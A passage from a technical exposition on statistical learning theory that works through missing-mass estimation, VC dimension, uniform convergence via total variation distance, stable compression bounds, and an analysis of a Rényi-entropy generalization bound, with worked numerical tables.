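Suppose that 100,000 examples contain 3,000 distinct inputs, of which 2,000 are singletons and 333 occur exactly twice. The estimated missing mass is 2,000/100,000 = 2%, with a typical error of about 0.05 percentage points by the formula above. Ben-Hamou and colleagues also derive a confidence interval that needs no assumption about the frequencies. At 95% confidence, it runs from 1.8% to 2.3%. (They prove it for a sample whose size is itself random, with mean n.)

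Projecting further requires the exponent γ. Under a power law, the number of singletons is proportional to n^(1/γ), so its logarithm is linear in ln n with slope 1/γ. If a random tenth of the sample has 430 singletons, the slope is log₁₀(2,000/430) ≈ 0.67, and γ is about 1.5. Ohannessian and Dahleh instead estimate 1/γ from a single sample by dividing the number of singletons by the number of distinct inputs, which here gives 2,000/3,000, also about 0.67. If the two estimates differed clearly, the frequencies would not follow one power law over this range. Because the ratio fluctuates, Ohannessian and Dahleh also divide the data into about √n blocks and average the ratios, which made the estimate steadier in a simulation with γ = 2. However, short blocks can bias the estimate, since the ratio equals 1/γ only for large samples.

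The estimated missing mass is the number of singletons divided by n, so it falls as n^(1/γ − 1), here about n^(−0.33). It is projected to be 0.9% at a million examples and 0.2% at about 100 million. The 100 million figure is uncertain because the count of 430 singletons varies by about 20 from sample to sample. That variation alone moves the slope 1/γ between about 0.65 and 0.69, and the number of examples needed to reach 0.2% between 70 and 170 million.

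We can use the same exponent to predict how many new inputs more data will bring. According to a formula from Ben-Hamou and colleagues, multiplying the sample size by τ adds about (τ^(1/γ) − 1) times the current number of distinct inputs. Doubling the data would add about 1,800 new inputs to the 3,000, and increasing it tenfold would add about 11,000.

Projecting the missing mass over a short range doesn't require an exponent. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) estimates that one more example lowers the missing mass by 2D/n², where D is again the number of inputs seen exactly twice. For the sample above, 10,000 more examples would lower it from 2% to about 1.93%, nearly the same as the power-law projection. The estimate stayed close to the truth in simulations with a uniform and a geometric distribution over 100 inputs. Over longer ranges it overstates the decrease, because each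 additional example lowers the missing mass by less than the one before.

### When the projection fails

A power-law projection assumes that the same pattern of frequencies continues beyond the rarest inputs in the sample. If the list of possible inputs is finite, the projection overestimates the missing mass. In the earlier table for Zipf's law with a million words, the missing mass is 0.47 at 10,000 examples and 0.31 at 100,000. A power law through these two points has γ ≈ 1.2 and projects 0.09 at 100 million examples, where the true value is 0.000009. It also implies that a memorizer needs about 2 × 10^13 examples for 1% error, but the true number is about 18 million.

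Plotting the number of singletons against n on logarithmic scales can reveal a departure from a power law. In the Zipf example, the slope is 0.82 between 10,000 and 100,000 examples, 0.69 between 100,000 and a million, and 0.24 between a million and 10 million. A slope that keeps falling suggests that the tail is lighter than a power law or that the list of possible inputs ends. A straight line up to the present n doesn't prove that the line will continue, since the list may end just beyond the rarest inputs seen so far.

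The tail can also be heavier than the sample suggests. Suppose that 99.9% of the probability follows a geometric distribution and the other 0.1% is spread evenly over a billion inputs. A sample of 100 examples will probably contain none of the billion, and the missing mass projected from it would approach zero. The true missing mass stays near 0.1% until the sample contains many billions of examples.

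Correlated data make even the estimate for the present sample wrong. Ben-Hamou and colleagues note that neither the words of a sentence nor the bases in a stretch of DNA are independent draws. A rare surname in a news story usually appears there several times, so it isn't a singleton, although few other stories contain it. The Good-Turing estimate then describes the next word of the stories already collected and is too low for a new story. Leaving out one story at a time and counting its words that occur in no other story estimates the right quantity if the stories are independent.

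Copies have a similar effect. If a data set contains every example twice, it has no singletons, and the estimate is zero. If someone has removed the duplicates, every remaining input is a singleton, and the estimate is 1. Neither value depends on the missing mass, so the counts must come from the data as originally drawn.

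## Uniform convergence: guarantees that hold for every hypothesis at once

The number of singletons can be used to estimate how often a memorizer will meet an unseen input. Other learners, such as those that fit a pattern, may also err on inputs they have seen, and a guarantee for them has to hold for whichever hypothesis they choose. Uniform convergence means that, with high probability, the training losses of all hypotheses in a class are simultaneously within ε of their expected losses. The learner can then choose a hypothesis from the class by any method, and its training loss will still be a reliable estimate of its expected loss.

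### VC dimension

Hoeffding's inequality covers one hypothesis fixed in advance. To cover N hypotheses, we can add up their failure probabilities, which replaces the guaranteed gap √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) with √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)). For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, going from one hypothesis to a million raises the gap only from 0.014 to 0.030.

Most hypothesis classes are infinite, but their hypotheses can label a given sample in only a limited number of ways. For example, a threshold rule answers "yes" to every number that is at least t and "no" to the rest. A hundred different numbers have 2^100 possible yes/no labelings, and threshold rules produce only 101 of them.

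A class shatters a set of inputs if it can label that set in every possible way. The VC dimension d of a class, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1971, is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Threshold rules have d = 1, because they can give a single number either label but can never label a smaller number "yes" and a larger one "no". If d is finite, the class can label n inputs in at most (en/d)^d ways once n exceeds d + 1. The logarithm of this bound grows only like d ln n, so the guaranteed gap shrinks as n grows.

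The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) proves that a class has uniform convergence over all input distributions exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. The sample size needed for a gap of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ is then (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², up to constant factors. The VC dimension often equals the number of adjustable parameters, but classifiers that output the sign of sin(θx) have one parameter, θ, and infinite VC dimension.

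A memorizer may end up with any labeling of the list of inputs. The class of all labelings shatters every finite set, so its VC dimension is infinite if the list is. The textbook's general bound on the gap is

(4 + √(ln τ)) / (δ√(2n)),

where τ is the largest number of ways in which the class can label 2n inputs. For all labelings, τ = 2^(2n), so ln τ grows as fast as 2n and the bound is at least 0.83/δ at every sample size. It is vacuous both in practice and in the limit.

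This bound does not depend on the probabilities p_j, so it is the same for the geometric distribution as for a power law with γ = 1.1. Refining the proof would not help, because a distribution-free bound must hold for the worst distribution at each n, such as the uniform distribution over student ID numbers in a school whose enrollment grows with n.

### Learnable, but at no fixed rate

The distribution that defeats the learner changes with n, whereas a real learner collects more data from one fixed distribution. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, therefore ask how fast the error falls when the constants in the rate may depend on the distribution. They assume noise-free labels that some hypothesis in the class fits perfectly or almost perfectly. Letting the constants depend on the distribution weakens the requirement enough that every class is learnable,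 including the class of all labelings.

*A Theory of Universal Learning* proves that only three rates are possible for a class of at least three hypotheses. The best achievable error falls exponentially in the sample size n, falls like 1/n, or can fall arbitrarily slowly. In the last case, for any learner and any sequence that tends to zero, some distribution keeps the learner's error above that sequence at infinitely many sample sizes.

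The rate depends on how long an opponent can keep naming inputs whose labels are still undetermined. Suppose the opponent names one input at a time and, whatever the earlier labels were, the class still contains a hypothesis for either label of the new input. If this can go on forever, the rate is no faster than 1/n. The rate is arbitrarily slow if it can go on forever even when the opponent names one input in the first round, two in the second, three in the third and so on, with every combination of labels still possible. The class of all labelings meets the second condition, since the opponent can name new inputs in each round.

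This doesn't contradict the memorizer's faster rates, which assume a particular form for the p_j.

A class can also have infinite VC dimension and still be easy to learn. In one of Bousquet and colleagues' examples, the inputs form groups of sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each hypothesis may answer "yes" only within a single group. The class shatters every group, so its VC dimension is infinite. But a learner can answer "no" until it sees one "yes", which identifies the group and leaves finitely many hypotheses. Its error falls exponentially for every distribution, and the tail affects only the constants. For example, if the "yes" inputs have total probability 1 in 10,000, the learner needs about 10,000 examples to see one.

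Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) show in *Fine-Grained Distribution-Dependent Learning Curves* that, for many classes, the best achievable error is at most a constant times d′/n plus a term that falls exponentially with n. The quantity d′ depends only on the class and is never larger than the VC dimension, while the speed of the exponential term depends on the distribution. For the class of all labelings, d′ is infinite, so this result gives no rate there either.

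Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, allow any relation between inputs and labels, including noisy ones. They measure how far the learner's error exceeds that of the best hypothesis in the class. For finite classes, this excess falls exponentially. For infinite classes, it falls almost exponentially, slightly faster than n^(−1/2), or arbitrarily slowly, depending on the class. The classes with arbitrarily slow rates are the same with and without noise, so noise doesn't change the result for the class of all labelings.

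### The worst gap is a distance between two distributions

A useful guarantee for all labelings has to depend on the probabilities p_j. Suppose again that every input has one correct label. Each hypothesis is then wrong on some set A of inputs. Its expected loss is the probability of A, and its training loss is the fraction of training examples in A. The class contains every labeling, so A can be any set of inputs.

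The largest gap over all hypotheses is therefore the largest amount by which the probability of a set exceeds its share of the sample. This is the total variation distance between the true distribution and the empirical distribution, which gives each input its share p̂_j of the sample. The set with the largest excess contains exactly the inputs that are underrepresented in the sample. Because the shortfalls of these inputs add up to the surpluses of the others, the distance equals

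½ (|p̂_1 − p_1| + |p̂_2 − p_2| + |p̂_3 − p_3| + …).

The ten earlier draws from p_j = 2^(−j) contained input 1 five times, input 2 three times, and inputs 3 and 5 once each. Inputs 3, 4, and all inputs from 6 on are underrepresented. A hypothesis that is wrong on exactly these inputs has a training loss of 0.1 and an expected loss of 0.219, so the worst gap is 0.119. The missing mass is 0.094.

The worst gap is at least the missing mass, because a hypothesis that is right on every input in the sample and wrong on all others has zero training loss and an expected loss equal to the missing mass. Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer (2020), in *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support*, prove the weaker statement that the expected missing mass is at most twice the expected distance. This hypothesis shows that the factor of two is unnecessary.

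The same argument works with noisy labels if we treat each input-label pair as one item. The pairs are also countable, and each hypothesis corresponds to the set of pairs it gets wrong. The distance between the true and empirical distributions of pairs is therefore an upper bound on the gap, but the gap may be smaller because not every set of pairs corresponds to a hypothesis.

### Frequent inputs and rare inputs

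This distance depends on the probabilities p_j. The number of times input j occurs in the sample has mean n p_j and variance at most n p_j, so its share p̂_j of the sample differs from p_j by at most √(p_j/n) on average. For an input with probability 0.01 and 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.001, a tenth of the probability.

For very rare inputs, the estimate √(p_j/n) is far too large. With p_j = 10^(−6) and the same sample, it is 10^(−5), ten times p_j. But the difference between p̂_j and p_j is at most their sum, which averages 2p_j. The distance includes a factor of ½, so on average input j adds at most ½√(p_j/n) to it, and also at most p_j. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *A sharp estimate of the binomial mean absolute deviation with applications*, call the two cases the "square root" regime and the "linear" regime.

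Using the first limit when p_j ≥ 1/n and the second otherwise gives their quantity

Λ_n = (sum of p_j over inputs with p_j < 1/n) + (1/(2√n)) × (sum of √p_j over inputs with p_j ≥ 1/n).

As Cohen and colleagues restate the result, the expected distance is between Λ_n/4 − 1/(4√n) and Λ_n for every distribution and every n ≥ 2. Λ_n always tends to zero, so the expected worst gap over all labelings does too, but the convergence can be arbitrarily slow, as it can be for the missing mass.

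Kontorovich and Painsky (2025) note that, for every distribution, the largest difference between any p̂_j and its p_j is at most of order √(ln(1/δ)/n) with probability 1 − δ. A slow rate can therefore only come from adding up small errors over very many inputs.

#### Rates for a power law and for exponential decay

The rates follow from substituting each distribution into Λ_n and replacing the sums with integrals. Under a power law p_j = C j^(−γ), the inputs with p_j ≥ 1/n are the first J = (nC)^(1/γ). The probability beyond rank J is about C J^(1−γ)/(γ − 1), which equals

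C^(1/γ) n^(−(γ−1)/γ) / (γ − 1).

The frequent inputs contribute √C/(2√n) times the sum of j^(−γ/2) up to J. This sum behaves differently on the two sides of γ = 2:

- If γ is below 2, the sum grows like J^(1−γ/2)/(1 − γ/2), and the frequent inputs add about C^(1/γ) n^(−(γ−1)/γ)/(2 − γ). This has the same exponent as the tail.
- If γ = 2, the sum is about ln J, so the total is of order (ln n)/√n.
- If γ is above 2, the sum stays finite however large J is, so the frequent inputs add a constant times n^(−1/2). The tail shrinks faster than that.

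Under exponential decay, the sum of √p_j is also finite, so the rate is again n^(−1/2).

Below γ = 2, the worst gap over all labelings thus shrinks at the memorizer's rate. It cannot shrink faster, because it is never smaller than the missing mass. Above γ = 2, it shrinks more slowly than the memorizer's error, because some hypotheses are wrong on inputs that carry about half of the probability, and the training loss of even one such hypothesis fluctuates by about 1/√n. The memorizer is never wrong on a frequent input, so its error can shrink faster than 1/√n.

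The next table compares the sample sizes for a memorizer with those at which the expected worst gap falls to 1%. The second column uses the average deviation of each input's count, which is more precise than Λ_n.

| Distribution | n for 1% memorizer error | n for an expected worst gap of 1% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, p_j = 2^(−j) | 144 | about 7,000 | 49 |
| Power law, γ = 2 | 4,800 | about 50,000 | 10 |
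| Power law, γ = 1.5 | 830,000 | about 4.2 million | 5 |
| Power law, γ = 1.1 | 3 × 10^22 | about 7 × 10^22 | 2 |

A guarantee for every labeling at once takes the least extra data, relative to what learning itself needs, when the distribution is hardest to learn. With γ = 1.1, nearly all of the worst gap is missing mass, and any learner facing arbitrary labels has to collect enough data to reduce that anyway. Under the geometric distribution, almost all of the gap comes from random fluctuation in how often the frequent inputs appear in the sample, which doesn't affect the memorizer.

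### A bound computed from the sample alone

Λ_n depends on the unknown probabilities. Cohen and colleagues replace it with a quantity that uses only the counts in the sample. If input j occurs X_j times, their quantity is

Φ = (√X_1 + √X_2 + √X_3 + …) / n,

and with probability at least 1 − δ the worst gap over all labelings is at most

Φ + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

For the counts 5, 3, 1 and 1 above, Φ = (2.24 + 1.73 + 1 + 1)/10 = 0.60. The second term is 1.29 at n = 10 and δ = 0.05, so the bound is vacuous for a sample this small. The actual worst gap was 0.119.

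The proof uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit pure noise. Each training example gets a random sign, +1 or −1, and we choose the set of inputs whose examples have the largest sum of signs. The empirical Rademacher complexity is the average of this largest sum over random signs, divided by n. A standard theorem bounds the worst gap by twice this value plus the second term above.

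For the class of all labelings, we can compute this maximum one input at a time. The best set includes an input exactly when its signs add up to more than zero. The sum of X_j random signs is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its average absolute value is at most √X_j, so the input adds at most ½√X_j on average. Doubling the total of these bounds and dividing by n gives Φ. An input seen once adds exactly ½ on average, so Φ is a close estimate when such inputs make up most of the sample.

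The next table applies the bound to 10,000 examples at 95% confidence, using the expected counts under each distribution. Cohen and colleagues do not evaluate the bound for particular distributions. In most cases, the bound computed from a single random sample is within about 0.01 of the value in the table.

| Distribution | Missing mass | Expected worst gap | Bound from the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
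| Geometric, p_j = 2^(−j) | 0.00014 | 0.0084 | 0.065 |
| Power law, γ = 2 | 0.0069 | 0.020 | 0.086 |
| Power law, γ = 1.5 | 0.044 | 0.069 | 0.16 |
| Power law, γ = 1.1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

None of these bounds is vacuous, although the class has infinite VC dimension. The second term, 0.041, is the same for all four and makes up most of the bound in the geometric case. At γ = 1.1 the bound is only a third above the memorizer's error, but it is too large to be very useful. A hundred times as much data lowers it only to 0.40 because of the distribution, whose missing mass is still 0.32 at a million examples.

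Cohen and colleagues also prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the worst gap is at least Φ/(4√2) − 3√(ln(2/δ)/n). The subtracted term is 0.058 at these sample sizes, so this lower limit is useful only for heavy tails or larger samples. They also show that no other estimate of the distribution, paired with its own error bound, can improve on this estimate and its bound by more than a constant factor in every case.

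#### The half-norm as an effective number of inputs

The square of the sum √p_1 + √p_2 + √p_3 + … is called the half-norm of the distribution. For V equally likely inputs it is exactly V. By the "square root" limit above, the expected worst gap is at most ½√(half-norm/n), so the half-norm acts as the number of inputs whose probabilities the sample must pin down. (Its logarithm is one of the Rényi entropies, which measure how spread out a distribution is.)

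The geometric distribution p_j = 2^(−j) has a half-norm of 5.8, and a power law with γ = 3 has a half-norm of 5.7. Uniform convergence is therefore almost equally hard for the two, even though a memorizer's error falls like 1/n for the geometric distribution and n^(−2/3) for the power law. The half-norm is infinite for power laws with γ ≤ 2.

Cohen and colleagues handle infinite half-norms by first dropping the rarest inputs, with total probability below 2εδ/9. If the half-norm of the rest is at most H, then a constant times max(H, ln(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough to bring the distance below ε with probability 1 − δ. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound, of order H/ε², for the hardest distributions with a given H. For a power law with γ below 2, H grows as ε shrinks, so the required sample grows faster than 1/ε².

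### Using zero training loss: compression bounds

Above γ = 2, uniform convergence has a slower rate than the memorizer because it also covers hypotheses that make training mistakes. With noise-free labels, a memorizer has zero training loss, and a guarantee for only such learners can be stronger. A hypothesis with expected loss ε gets all m fresh examples right with probability at most e^(−εm), so ruling it out takes a few times 1/ε examples. Measuring a loss near one half to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² examples.

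The m examples must be fresh, meaning the hypothesis does not depend on them. Sample compression makes this possible by selecting k of the n training examples and building the hypothesis from those alone. For noise-free labels, the classical bound on the expected loss is of order k ln(n/k)/n. *A New Lower Bound for Agnostic Learning with Sample Compression Schemes* (2018) restates the known result that the logarithm is unavoidable for compression schemes in general.

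The logarithm disappears if the scheme is stable, meaning that removing examples it did not select leaves its hypothesis unchanged. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) proved this first. The proof divides the n examples into 2k equal blocks. The k selected examples lie in at most k of the blocks, and by stability the scheme would have built the same hypothesis from those blocks alone. The other half of the data therefore serves as a fresh test set. There are fewer than 4^k ways to choose the blocks, so a union bound over the choices adds a term of only k ln 4.

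Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, extend the result to schemes whose k depends on the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis with zero training loss has an expected loss of at most

(2/(n − 2k)) × (k ln 4 + ln((k + 1)(k + 2)/δ)), provided k < n/2.

A memorizer with a fixed guess for unseen inputs fits this definition, because it can keep the first copy of each input and drop the rest without changing its predictions. Its k is the number of distinct inputs in the sample. The expected value of k/n is the time-averaged missing mass, which also determined the effect of noisy labels. Under a power law, the compression bound therefore falls at the same rate as the memorizer's error, n^(−(γ−1)/γ), for every γ above 1. Under exponential decay, it falls like (ln n)/n, far faster than the n^(−1/2) rate of uniform convergence.

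A sample of 10,000 examples from the geometric distribution contains about 14 distinct inputs, and the bound at 95% confidence is about 0.006. With γ = 2, the sample contains about 138 distinct inputs and the bound is 0.042, half the uniform bound. With γ = 1.5, it contains about 655 and the bound is 0.21, worse than the uniform bound of 0.16. With γ = 1.1, it contains about 5,300, so k exceeds n/2 and the bound does not apply. For this γ, the bound drops below 1 only at around 300 million examples.

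The reversal comes from the constants. For large n, the compression bound under a power law is 2 ln 4 × γ ≈ 2.8γ times the memorizer's error, or 4.2 times at γ = 1.5. At moderate n, the n − 2k in the denominator makes this factor larger. The worst gap of uniform convergence tends to only 1.8 times the missing mass at γ = 1.5 and 1.07 times at γ = 1.1.

Hanneke and Kontorovich also bound the probability of the inputs on which hypotheses with zero training loss disagree. For the class of all labelings, these are the inputs not in the sample, so their theorem limits the missing mass to a constant times (distinct count + ln(1/δ))/n. This bound applies to every hypothesis that fits the sample perfectly, not just the memorizer. For this class, however, the Good-Turing estimate is tighter because it counts only the singletons.

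#### Noisy labels

If labels are noisy, a hypothesis copied from stored examples generally no longer has zero training loss, and compression loses its advantage. Hanneke and Kontorovich's bound for this case limits the gap to order √(k/n). For a memorizer that copies one stored label per input, this is n^(−(γ−1)/(2γ)), which shrinks more slowly than the uniform convergence bound for every γ.

At γ = 2 and 10,000 examples, it is 0.29. With two possible labels, the uniform bound applied to input-label pairs is at most 0.10, because splitting an input into two pairs multiplies its √p_j term by at most √2. So with noise, the uniform bound is tighter, even though it covers every labeling and does not use how the learner chose its hypothesis.

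#### Learners that keep few examples

For a learner that shares structure across inputs, k can be far smaller than the number of distinct inputs. A support vector machine separates two classes of points with the plane that leaves the widest margin between them. Hanneke and Kontorovich note that in d dimensions it is a stable compression scheme of size d + 1. If a plane perfectly separates a sample of 10,000 examples in ten dimensions, the machine's expected loss is at most 0.004 with 95% confidence. This bound is the same for every input distribution, because k does not grow with the number of rare inputs.

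## Rényi entropy: a generalization bound that depends only on the data distribution

The total variation bound covers every labeling at once, so it depends on the input distribution but not on the learner. Suzuki and Wang look for a bound of the same kind that summarizes the distribution in a single number, its Rényi entropy. They want to explain why extremely large models still generalize. If the generalization gap depends only on the data, it does not grow with model size.

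### Entropy as a number of inputs

For an order α between 0 and 1, the Rényi entropy is

H_α = ln(p_1^α + p_2^α + p_3^α + …) / (1 − α).

With V equally likely inputs, the sum is V^(1−α), so H_α = ln V for every α. For any other distribution, e^(H_α) is an effective number of inputs, meaning the number of equally likely inputs that would have the same entropy. At α = 1/2, e^(H_α) is the half-norm. As α approaches 1, H_α approaches the Shannon entropy, the average of ln(1/p_j) over inputs drawn from the distribution.

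Raising probabilities to a power α below 1 enlarges small ones relative to large ones, so rare inputs count for more when α is low. At α = 0.9, the effective number is 4.2 for the geometric distribution p_j = 2^(−j), 6.3 for a power law with γ = 2, and 43 for γ = 1.5. It is infinite for γ = 1.1, because the sum for a power law is finite only if α is above 1/γ. Under exponential decay, the sum is finite for every α above 0.

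### The theorem

Suzuki and Wang require the learner to be deterministic, so that the same sample always produces the same hypothesis, and to ignore the order of the examples. Gradient descent meets both conditions if it starts from a fixed point and uses the whole sample at every step. The hypothesis then depends only on the sample's histogram, which records how many times each example occurs. An example here is an input together with its label, but if every input has one correct label, the examples have the same probabilities p_j as the inputs.

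For a loss between 0 and 1, the theorem limits the generalization gap with probability at least 1 − δ. Without its constants and smaller terms, the limit is

√((κ + √(n ln(1/δ))) × (ln n)/n), where κ = n^α e^((1−α)H_α).

The entropy term κ is a weighted geometric mean of the sample size and the effective number of inputs. The bound holds for every α from 0 to 1, so one can choose the α that makes κ smallest. The second term, √(n ln(1/δ)), allows for random fluctuation between samples, and no part of the formula depends on the model.

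### Counting histograms

The proof starts from the fact that a learner of this kind can return at most one hypothesis per histogram. For V possible examples and a sample of size n, the number of histograms is n + V − 1 choose V − 1, a standard result that *Simple and Sharp Generalization Bounds via Lifting* (2025) restates. With ten possible examples and a sample of 10,000, there are 10^10,000 different sequences but only about 3 × 10^30 histograms. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to that many hypotheses at once, limits the gap to 0.061 with 95% confidence, even for a model with a trillion parameters.

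This count is useless for a long list, because its logarithm grows roughly like V ln n, and it is infinite for an infinite list. But most histograms are extremely improbable, and the proof can set aside a set of them with small total probability. Which histograms remain depends only on the distribution, so the corresponding hypotheses are fixed before anyone draws the sample, as Hoeffding's inequality requires.

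A likely histogram contains few distinct examples. If it contains k of them, each occurs between 1 and n times, so there are at most n^k ways to choose the counts. Taking the logarithm of n^k and dividing by n gives (k ln n)/n, the main form of the theorem's bound. The remaining step is to bound k.

Input j appears in the sample with probability at most n p_j, and at most 1. The expected distinct count is therefore at most the sum of min(1, n p_j) over all inputs. Since min(1, u) never exceeds u^α for α between 0 and 1, this sum is at most

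(n p_1)^α + (n p_2)^α + (n p_3)^α + … = n^α e^((1−α)H_α) = κ.

The distinct count can exceed its expected value in a particular sample. Replacing one of the n examples changes the count by at most 1, so a general inequality for such quantities limits the excess to order √n, which is the fluctuation term.

### A gap in the proof, and a shorter route

The proof has an error in the step that counts the likely histograms. The lemma used there accounts for how many distinct examples occur but not for which ones. Suppose the sample is a single draw from two equally likely examples. There are two possible histograms, each with probability 1/2, but the lemma allows fewer than two.

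For a power law, one can correct the count by also specifying which inputs occur. With γ = 2 and 10,000 examples, all the examples fall within the first 608,000 ranks with probability at least 99%. Specifying one of these inputs adds ln(608,000) ≈ 13.3 to the ln(10,000) ≈ 9.2 for the number of times it occurs, so the logarithm somewhat more than doubles. The added term grows as γ approaches 1, because the sample then includes inputs much further down the ranking.

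The total variation distance gives a simpler proof of the theorem that works for every distribution. On average, input j adds at most p_j to the distance, and also at most √(p_j/n). The smaller of these two numbers equals √p_j × √(min(p_j, 1/n)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of these products is at most the square root of

(p_1 + p_2 + …) × (min(p_1, 1/n) + min(p_2, 1/n) + …).

The first factor is 1. The second is the sum of min(1, n p_j) divided by n, which is at most κ/n. The expected distance is therefore at most √(κ/n). Replacing one example changes the distance by at most 1/n, so with probability at least 1 − δ the gap is at most

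√(κ/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

This is smaller than the theorem's bound because it lacks the factor ln n and its fluctuation term is only of order 1/√n. The theorem is therefore true despite the error in its proof.

The shorter proof also removes both conditions on the learner. Suzuki and Wang list stochastic training as a limitation of their result, because most large networks learn from small random batches, and the final network depends on the order of those batches. The total variation distance bounds the gap of every hypothesis simultaneously, so the bound holds even if the learner uses random numbers or the order of the data to choose a hypothesis.

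The histogram argument also extends to randomized learners. *On the Generalization Error of Differentially Private Algorithms via Typicality* (2026) considers a learner whose probabilities of returning each hypothesis depend only on the histogram. To measure how much the returned hypothesis reveals about the sample, it finds the highest probability of returning each hypothesis on any sample, adds these probabilities over all hypotheses, and takes the logarithm. For a deterministic learner, this is the logarithm of the number of hypotheses it can return. For a randomized learner on a list of V possible examples, it is at most (V − 1) ln(n + 1), about the same as before. This version requires the list to be finite and still excludes learners that depend on the order of the examples.

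### How much data the bound requires

The entropy term grows slowly under exponential decay. With α = 1/ln n, the factor n^α equals e, and κ is at most a constant times ln n. Under a power law, α must be greater than 1/γ. Setting α = 1/γ + 1/ln n makes κ about n^(1/γ) ln n, up to a constant factor.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, Suzuki and Wang conclude that reaching a generalization gap of ε takes about ε^(−2) examples under exponential decay and about ε^(−2γ/(γ−1)) under a power law. The bound tends to zero in both cases as the number of examples grows, but more slowly under a power law, as expected.

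Their summary table of these rates omits the fluctuation term. Under exponential decay, that term grows like √n, far faster than the entropy term's ln n, so the theorem's bound falls only like n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithms. Halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data instead of four, and reaching a gap of ε takes about ε^(−4) examples. The same rate holds for every power law with γ above 2, where n^(1/γ) is smaller than √n. For γ below 2, the entropy term is larger and the table is correct.

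The next table gives the exponent of 1/ε in the number of examples that each result requires, without logarithms.

| Distribution | Memorizer's error | Worst gap over all labelings | Entropy term alone | Full theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Power law, γ = 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Power law, γ = 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Power law, γ = 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Power law, γ = 1.1 | 11 | 11 | 22 | 22 |

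The exponent of 4 under exponential decay comes from the proof technique. The inequality behind the fluctuation term uses only that one example changes the distinct count by at most 1. This makes the bound loose when most examples repeat a common input, since replacing one of them usually doesn't change the count. Ben-Hamou and colleagues prove a sharper inequality, in which the typical fluctuation is about the square root of the expected number of inputs that appear exactly once. For p_j = 2^(−j), that number stays near 1.4 at any large n. At 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the fluctuation term drops from about 155 to about 5.

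The sharper inequality restores the rates in the summary table for every distribution. The expected number of singletons never exceeds the expected distinct count, which is at most κ, so the fluctuation is at most of order √κ plus a constant.

It doesn't restore the exponents of the worst gap, which are half as large for γ of 2 or less. The loss here comes from converting the number of distinct inputs into a gap. A bound of the form √(k/n) treats each distinct input as one more parameter whose value the learner could choose to fit noise. Under a heavy tail, most distinct inputs are rare, and an input with probability far below 1/n can add at most its own probability to the gap. The total variation distance reflects this limit, so it shrinks in proportion to k/n when γ is below 2. For example, if k/n is 0.01, √(k/n) is 0.1.

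At α = 1/2, the entropy bound is weaker than the total variation bound. Its entropy term is √(κ/n) = (half-norm/n)^(1/4), whereas the total variation argument gives a bound of ½(half-norm/n)^(1/2) on the expected worst gap. For the geometric distribution and 10,000 examples, the entropy term is 0.16 and the total variation bound is 0.012.

### The bound at realistic sample sizes

The next table uses 10,000 examples and, for each distribution, the α that minimizes κ. The fourth column is the entropy term after the improvements above. It omits the logarithm and the fluctuation term, so the theorem's bound is larger.

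| Distribution | Expected distinct count | κ | √(κ/n) | Expected worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, p_j = 2^(−j) | 14 | 35 | 0.059 | 0.0084 |
| Power law, γ = 2 | 138 | 1,040 | 0.32 | 0.020 |
| Power law, γ = 1.5 | 655 | 4,030 | 0.64 | 0.069 |
| Power law, γ = 1.1 | 5,300 | 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.52 |

κ overstates the distinct count by a factor of between 2 and 8, because u^α is a crude substitute for min(1, u) when u is close to 1 or far above it. In the geometric case, a simplified formula for exponential decay gives 39 instead of 35. The fluctuation term of 155 is four times as large, and it more than doubles the theorem's bound.

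At γ = 2, with the constants that Suzuki and Wang derive for power laws, the theorem's bound drops below 1 at about 1.1 million examples. Computing the smallest κ exactly reduces this to about 80,000. At 1.1 million examples, the expected worst gap over all labelings is about 0.003, and a memorizer errs on fewer than one new input in a thousand. In practice, the bound is vacuous over most of the range of sample sizes in which a learner's error falls from its initial level to nearly zero.

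With γ = 1.1, the best α at 10,000 examples is 1, where κ = n and the entropy has no influence on the bound. This happens whenever ln n is below the Shannon entropy. The logarithm of κ is a convex function of α whose slope at α = 1 is ln n minus the Shannon entropy, so when that slope is negative, lowering α only makes κ larger. A power law with γ = 1.1 has a Shannon entropy of 12.7, so the theorem gives no useful bound until n exceeds e^12.7, or about 340,000. Even then, κ/n falls very slowly as n grows.

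### Whether the entropy is really necessary

Suzuki and Wang also prove a lower bound, which they present as evidence that their upper bound is tight. It is a version of the no-free-lunch theorem, which says that no learner does well on every possible task. The usual version allows any input distribution. Theirs takes the entropy into account and shows that successful learning requires a corresponding amount of data.

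A uniform distribution makes this true. If V inputs are equally likely, the effective number of inputs is V for every order α. As with Seldin's student ID numbers, a sample of V/2 examples is too small for any learner when the labels are arbitrary. So for every value of the entropy, some distribution with that entropy requires about e^(H_α) examples. For uniform distributions, the upper bound is also close to the best possible bound on the worst gap, because both require about V/ε² examples, up to logarithms.

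Other distributions with the same entropy can be far easier to learn. Suppose that one input has probability 0.999999 and a trillion others share the remaining millionth. The half-norm of this distribution is about a million, the same as for a million equally likely inputs. A memorizer needs about 4.6 million examples to reach 1% error on the uniform distribution, but its expected error on the skewed one is about 0.000002 after a single example. Choosing α well only partly tightens the upper bound for the skewed distribution. At 10,000 examples the smallest κ is about 790, so √(κ/n) is still 0.28.

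Enough data relative to the entropy therefore guarantees a small gap. That much data is necessary only in the worst case among distributions with the same entropy. By contrast, Jiang's lower bound of half the expected missing mass holds for each distribution separately, and a memorizer attains it.

### A distribution with infinite entropy

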